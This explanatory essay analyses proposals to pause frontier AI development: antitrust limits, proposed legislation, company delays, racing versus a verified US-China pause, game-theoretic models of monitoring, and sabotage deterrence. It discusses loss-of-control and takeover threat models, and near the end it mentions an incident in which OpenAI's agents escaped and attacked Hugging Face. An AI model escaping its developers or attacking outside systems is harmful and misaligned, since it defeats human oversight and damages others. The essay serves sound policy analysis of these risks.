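In 1969 the American government sued the main carmakers under antitrust law for allegedly agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. A good motive may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that defended an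 agreed pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

No court has ruled on an AI pause, and judges might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently than a general agreement to stop. But the legal uncertainty discourages several measures that make a pause easier to keep, such as private assurances between rivals, agreed penalties, and payments to a party tempted to leave. It may also partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have acted separately and appealed to each other in public.

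Companies can lawfully reduce the problem by slowing down individually or by lobbying together for a law that binds them all. They can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A company that cited antitrust law as its reason for not pausing, but never asked the department, would have made little effort to find a lawful way to pause.

Amodei prefers legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his view that only a law can ensure that companies comply widely. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for one:

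- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would keep a new model from immediately helping to build the next one.
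- An agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards.

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. A legal requirement to wait would remove much of American companies' fear of being the only one to do so. It would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

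### Google's releases

Google announced no comparable delay that autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

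The dates do not support the conclusion that Google took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. All four releases came before Amodei's announcement on 30 November. Anthropic had told investors about the delay in a prospectus on 26 October, but developing a frontier model takes far longer than the three weeks between that date and 18 November. Google could have hurried a release that was nearly ready, though nothing suggests that it did. Its releases are better evidence that the slowdown did not extend to the whole industry. Any response by Google to the delay is more likely to appear in what it trains during 2027.

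### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up almost half its lead. The loss may be greater when progress is fast. METR reported on 5 November that on well-specified tasks, the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before.

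The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic kept smaller research projects going. Amodei acknowledged in a note that these projects would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Anthropic also made changes that are harder to reverse than a change of schedule. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. It says it also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

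Investors did not treat the delay as a serious setback. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors.

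The cost to OpenAI is harder to estimate. The company says its September pause was expensive but has published no figure. Siddiqui reported that it was also short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, since it can use some of the same computers to serve customers.

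Both companies therefore seem to have made a real sacrifice, though they kept selling their existing products, and Anthropic released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches observes that the company is the only source for the original November date, and that it alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to start. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

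The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a company that misleads investors risks legal penalties. Five weeks before Amodei's announcement, it mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something.

The 14-day rule will be harder to check. A computer log could show which projects used a new model, but Anthropic has not said that it will publish one or that anyone will inspect it. The rule also exempts safety research, and an experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases.

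Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let evaluators in, which the physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974 never did. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* gives the companies credit for letting evaluators in, but not for delivering the employee-like access they promised, since they still want to protect trade secrets.

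Even with perfect verification, Anthropic's six-week delay would be a poor test of whether rivals can keep a pause. A company with a 20% chance each month of abandoning a delay would still complete six weeks almost three times in four, so completing it would be weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic's rivals had also agreed to nothing, so its delay cannot show whether they would have kept an agreement.

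### Who gains from a slower race

A company that is ahead may want a slower race for selfish reasons. Eisenhower found a halt in nuclear testing attractive in 1958 because the United States led in nuclear weapons, and a limit on AI could similarly keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei's proposed law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objected that established companies could afford the lawyers and would end up writing the rules. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares, so it could pay for evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a company trying to catch up.

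Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings have often coincided with a product launch or a sale of shares. It contrasts the second essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic official later said the company would revise that part, and in the essay Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

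The timing is weak evidence of motive, because a company that releases models every few weeks almost always has something new to sell when it makes a statement. A leading company acting purely out of self-interest would also have little reason to delay its next model before any law required it. Self-interest doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour well either, since it gave competitors information about its progress that it could have kept secret.

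Amodei has a different account of why a company might gain from caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others both to adopt its safety practices, which he considers inadequate, and to race to superintelligence.

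Restraint can be both sincere and self-interested, as it was for Eisenhower. Most plausibly, Anthropic accepted a modest delay because it feared the risks, and could do so because it was not far behind anyone. A company that was losing might have decided differently. This reading also fits Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which makes its willingness to pause depend on its lead.

It remains unclear whether Amodei would accept a full pause if every rival joined. In the second essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A pause that included China would address only his worry about authoritarian states. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want a pause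 on those terms. If he would, better verification could make an agreement possible; otherwise, Anthropic would have reason to refuse even if it trusted every other party completely.

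## A Manhattan Project for AI or a verified pause between the United States and China

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work, and an American law could slow the rest of the industry, but neither would bind China. Some Americans therefore want their government to build the most powerful AI first, in a programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. Others want the United States and China to pause together, with each checking that the other has stopped.

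### The case for racing

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at every mental task. Axios (2025) reported that politicians in both parties wanted to outcompete China and that Congress did not intend to regulate the industry much.

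Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had set out the reasoning that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that superintelligence would give a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's 2024 paper *The Manhattan Trap*). If he is right, the United States cannot risk letting China finish first. People who favour racing add that relying on an agreement would be naive, and that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. In October 2024, Amodei similarly wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

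Conant made much the same argument for the atomic bomb in 1942, but the Allies had little danger to weigh from their own bomb once physicists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept this argument's premises but try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. The advantage is decisive only if AI improves in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or see defeat coming and intervene. The system also has to overcome nuclear deterrence.

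If so, an American project would give China and Russia a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do, in which case they are not racing and the United States has no need to.
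- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres.
- Its rivals think they may win, which means that the race is too close to leave time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the results, the United States loses its lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

On these assumptions, losing control of the system would also be worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's army too, and a sudden leap in its abilities would leave little time to develop new controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their country, so an American victory might end American democracy, which it was supposed to defend.

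The first two dangers seem to follow from the premises. The third would deter a government that values democracy, but it might attract a leader who expected to be in control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the two countries are in a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table fits a stag hunt only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) They do not calculate how confident a country must be that the other will hold back for holding back to be its better choice, but with these payoffs the threshold is 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11%.

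That low figure comes from the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9.9, the required confidence would be 91%. Katzke and Futerman argue that less trust is needed as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but that gap is the same in both cases.

Another of their examples requires high confidence that China will hold back. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it, but also a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that China would too. If it put the combined risk of war, lost control and a coup at 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure. To hold back with 11% confidence, it would have to think that racing was 89% likely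 to end in disaster.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they cannot show that a little trust would be enough. They make a good case that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive should also consider it very dangerous. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject the claims that it would be decisive and very dangerous, and still want the United States to stay ahead.

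### Whether inspectors could verify a pause

Katzke and Futerman think states could check whether a rival was building superintelligence. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to prove compliance but not so much that they expose a country's defences. In a later study, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control is easiest when military and civilian uses can be clearly told apart, and when armies and economies do not yet depend on the technology.

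AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence passes them, because building it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody can depend on a system that does not exist yet.

The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first half is doubtful. Satellite images can be used to find a data centre and estimate its power use, but not to tell whether its chips are training a more powerful model, doing safety research or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to look inside, and might learn company or military secrets. The consultants of 1946 faced this problem with plants that could make fuel for either power stations or bombs.

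Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn less by accident. They concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Either development would help a country that wanted to cheat, and a long pause would allow time for both.

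In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford think that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative inventions, for example by adding devices that monitor traffic between AI chips. But engineers would still have to develop much of this equipment and test it against a government determined to defeat it. A pause that began now would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and visits by inspectors. These would probably reveal a huge new data centre, but they might miss a forbidden training run in an old one.

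Katzke and Futerman reply that verification does not need to be perfect in a stag hunt. They also expect each state to trust the other more once it sees that the other is rational, so inspections would matter mostly at the start. Soviet leaders decided to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it, which is a reason for doubt.

### How superintelligence differs from the bomb

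| | Atomic bomb | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the builder | Physicists could calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere | Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control, and experts disagree about it |
| Finishing line | A test explosion | No agreed test |
| Visibility | Countries could hide plants in wartime, but not tests in the atmosphere | Large data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not |
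| Civilian uses | Nuclear power, still years away in 1945 | Companies sell similar but weaker systems to millions of people |
| Retaliation | A rival could deter attack once it had bombs of its own | A decisive system would have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating |

The shared danger is the best reason to expect a pause on superintelligence to be more stable than one on the atomic bomb would have been. A German bomb would have threatened the Allies, but their own bomb did not. An uncontrollable AI would threaten every country, including the one that built it. But because nobody can calculate this risk in advance, two governments can disagree about it for years, and the one that thinks the risk is small will see a prisoner's dilemma, in which it gains by breaking the pause whatever the other does.

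The lack of a clear endpoint makes an agreement harder to write. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge against the hydrogen bomb that didn't rely on inspectors, because a test would probably have revealed a breach. An AI system might become dangerous during training or inside a laboratory, without any event that outsiders could observe. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a limit well below superintelligence, such as a score on Pachocki's measure of prediction, and hope that it was low enough.

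A pause would sacrifice some of AI's civilian benefits, but fewer than it might seem, because companies could keep selling their existing models while they stopped work on better ones, as Anthropic did in November 2026. They would still need their data centres and would want to build more, so a country could assemble the equipment it needed to break the pause while staying within the rules.

Both sides of the argument depend most on whether a country could still retaliate. No Soviet test in 1961 could have removed the Americans' ability to strike back. If nuclear weapons would still deter a country that had superintelligence, finishing second would be bad but survivable. A pause would then be easier to keep, because each side could tolerate some cheating. The case for a crash programme would also be weaker, and so would Katzke and Futerman's reason to expect a preemptive attack.

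### Plan A and the time to respond

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has published a detailed proposal for a joint pause called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent.

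In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to study how long such a pause could last. He takes some inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chooses others for illustration, so the results in months are not forecasts.

The model begins with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research advances at a steady speed, then

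catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, the follower catches up in 12 months. The full model, in which AI also speeds up AI research, gives the same time because Gan set it to match the AI Futures Project's judgement.

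With this lead, the leader can pause alone for a time. In the scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause can last longer, however, and after 36 months the chance is 2.3%.

These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the model's final stage, an AI better than human scientists in every field. If the other country's work remains dangerous until it also reaches that stage, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the one-sided pause and 79% even with a joint pause of 24 months.

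The catch-up time shrinks during a joint pause, even though both countries obey it, because they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its work. Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a breach. That is soon enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day, but if it starts a year later, it will have overtaken the leader before the inspectors find anything.

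### How much monitoring a pause needs

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone cannot sustain the pause, as it could in Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt. For the pause to last, each country must fear that the other would discover a breach in time and resume work.

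A country that keeps the pause gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that breaks it gets 1.0 if its rival discovers the breach in time and 3.2 if not. Breaking the pause therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If inspectors would find a breach at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383 / w to reach that threshold.

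Each country's monitoring costs 27m. Since a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay more than that:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

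Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
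| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause less dangerous, and so more valuable to both sides. The pause in the example is due to end after 36 months, so from 31.8 months on, the leader will restart before a side that cheats can catch up. The model no longer applies after that point, but cooperation may still hold.

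None of these dates is close to the five years of Plan A, but Gan does not show that Plan A would fail. Its negotiators could limit new chips as well as new models, which would slow the fall in the response window. They would also have from 2029 to 2035 to make monitoring cheaper. The results suggest that an agreement should require faster detection as it ages, and that its negotiators should worry about growing chip stocks even if neither country's AI is improving.

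### What Gan's dates depend on

In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. These risks are much lower than those in the scenario used for the rest of the model. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than resume work after it discovers a breach. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Six months of safety research make a race safe enough for the leader's threat to resume work to be believable, and cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

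A lower risk does not solve the problem. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to retaliate is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that neither country will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days. Greater danger makes restraint more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but it can also make retaliation too frightening to carry out, so it does not always help a pause.

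A breach may also be less useful than Gan assumes in the example. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive in itself, but even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the final stage first, about four months after restarting. If only finishing first counts, the follower has little reason to cheat. Two equal countries would have more reason to worry, because a secret programme would immediately put one of them ahead.

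Deterrence also leaves much risk. When the chance of discovery is 32%, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. A country that feared conquest might want to reduce that chance to 10%. By Gan's formula, it would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. This would cost 5.2, far more than the pause is worth in the example.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a race without relying on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to dominance can sabotage the rival's AI project, first by secretly spoiling its training runs, then by open cyberattack and finally by bombing its data centres. In their view, AI projects are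 so easy to disrupt that no state can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and warn that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke such attacks.

If the threat of sabotage works, it reduces the temptation to race alone. Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of a race. Both papers could be right, since the threat might prevent most attempts at dominance but start a war if it failed.

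Saboteurs, like inspectors, have to know which data centre matters and how close the project is to success. If it is unclear what counts as success, a government might wait until it was too late or attack a harmless project, which would bring back Schelling's problem of false alarms.

The threat also lasts only as long as an attack would succeed. A country could move its data centres underground or spread its work over many sites, and its rivals might feel they had to strike before it finished. Inspections would make sabotage less dangerous by giving both sides better information. The possibility of sabotage would also give the parties to a treaty a way to punish violations other than resuming the race.

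### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Beijing responded angrily when Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling his essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urged all parties to work together on AI. President Trump played down calls to slow development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

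Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while denying it computing power. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Both would give the United States more time to answer a breach. But China may see these measures as an attempt to keep it behind, which would give it less reason to sign an agreement.

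Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

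On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. At a regional summit in the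 same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The governments still had to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

An incident channel would help even countries that kept racing. If an AI system escaped its developers and attacked foreign computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating it as an act of war. Shared testing methods could also bring the two governments closer to agreeing on the danger, which a pause would require, but neither measure lets one side check what the other is building.

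Trump's public statements suggest that he values winning more than a joint pause. If he means them, better inspections would not be enough to persuade him. Xi's statements fit a stag hunt better, but he has less to lose by calling for restraint while China is behind, and he has not publicly offered to stop Chinese development. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
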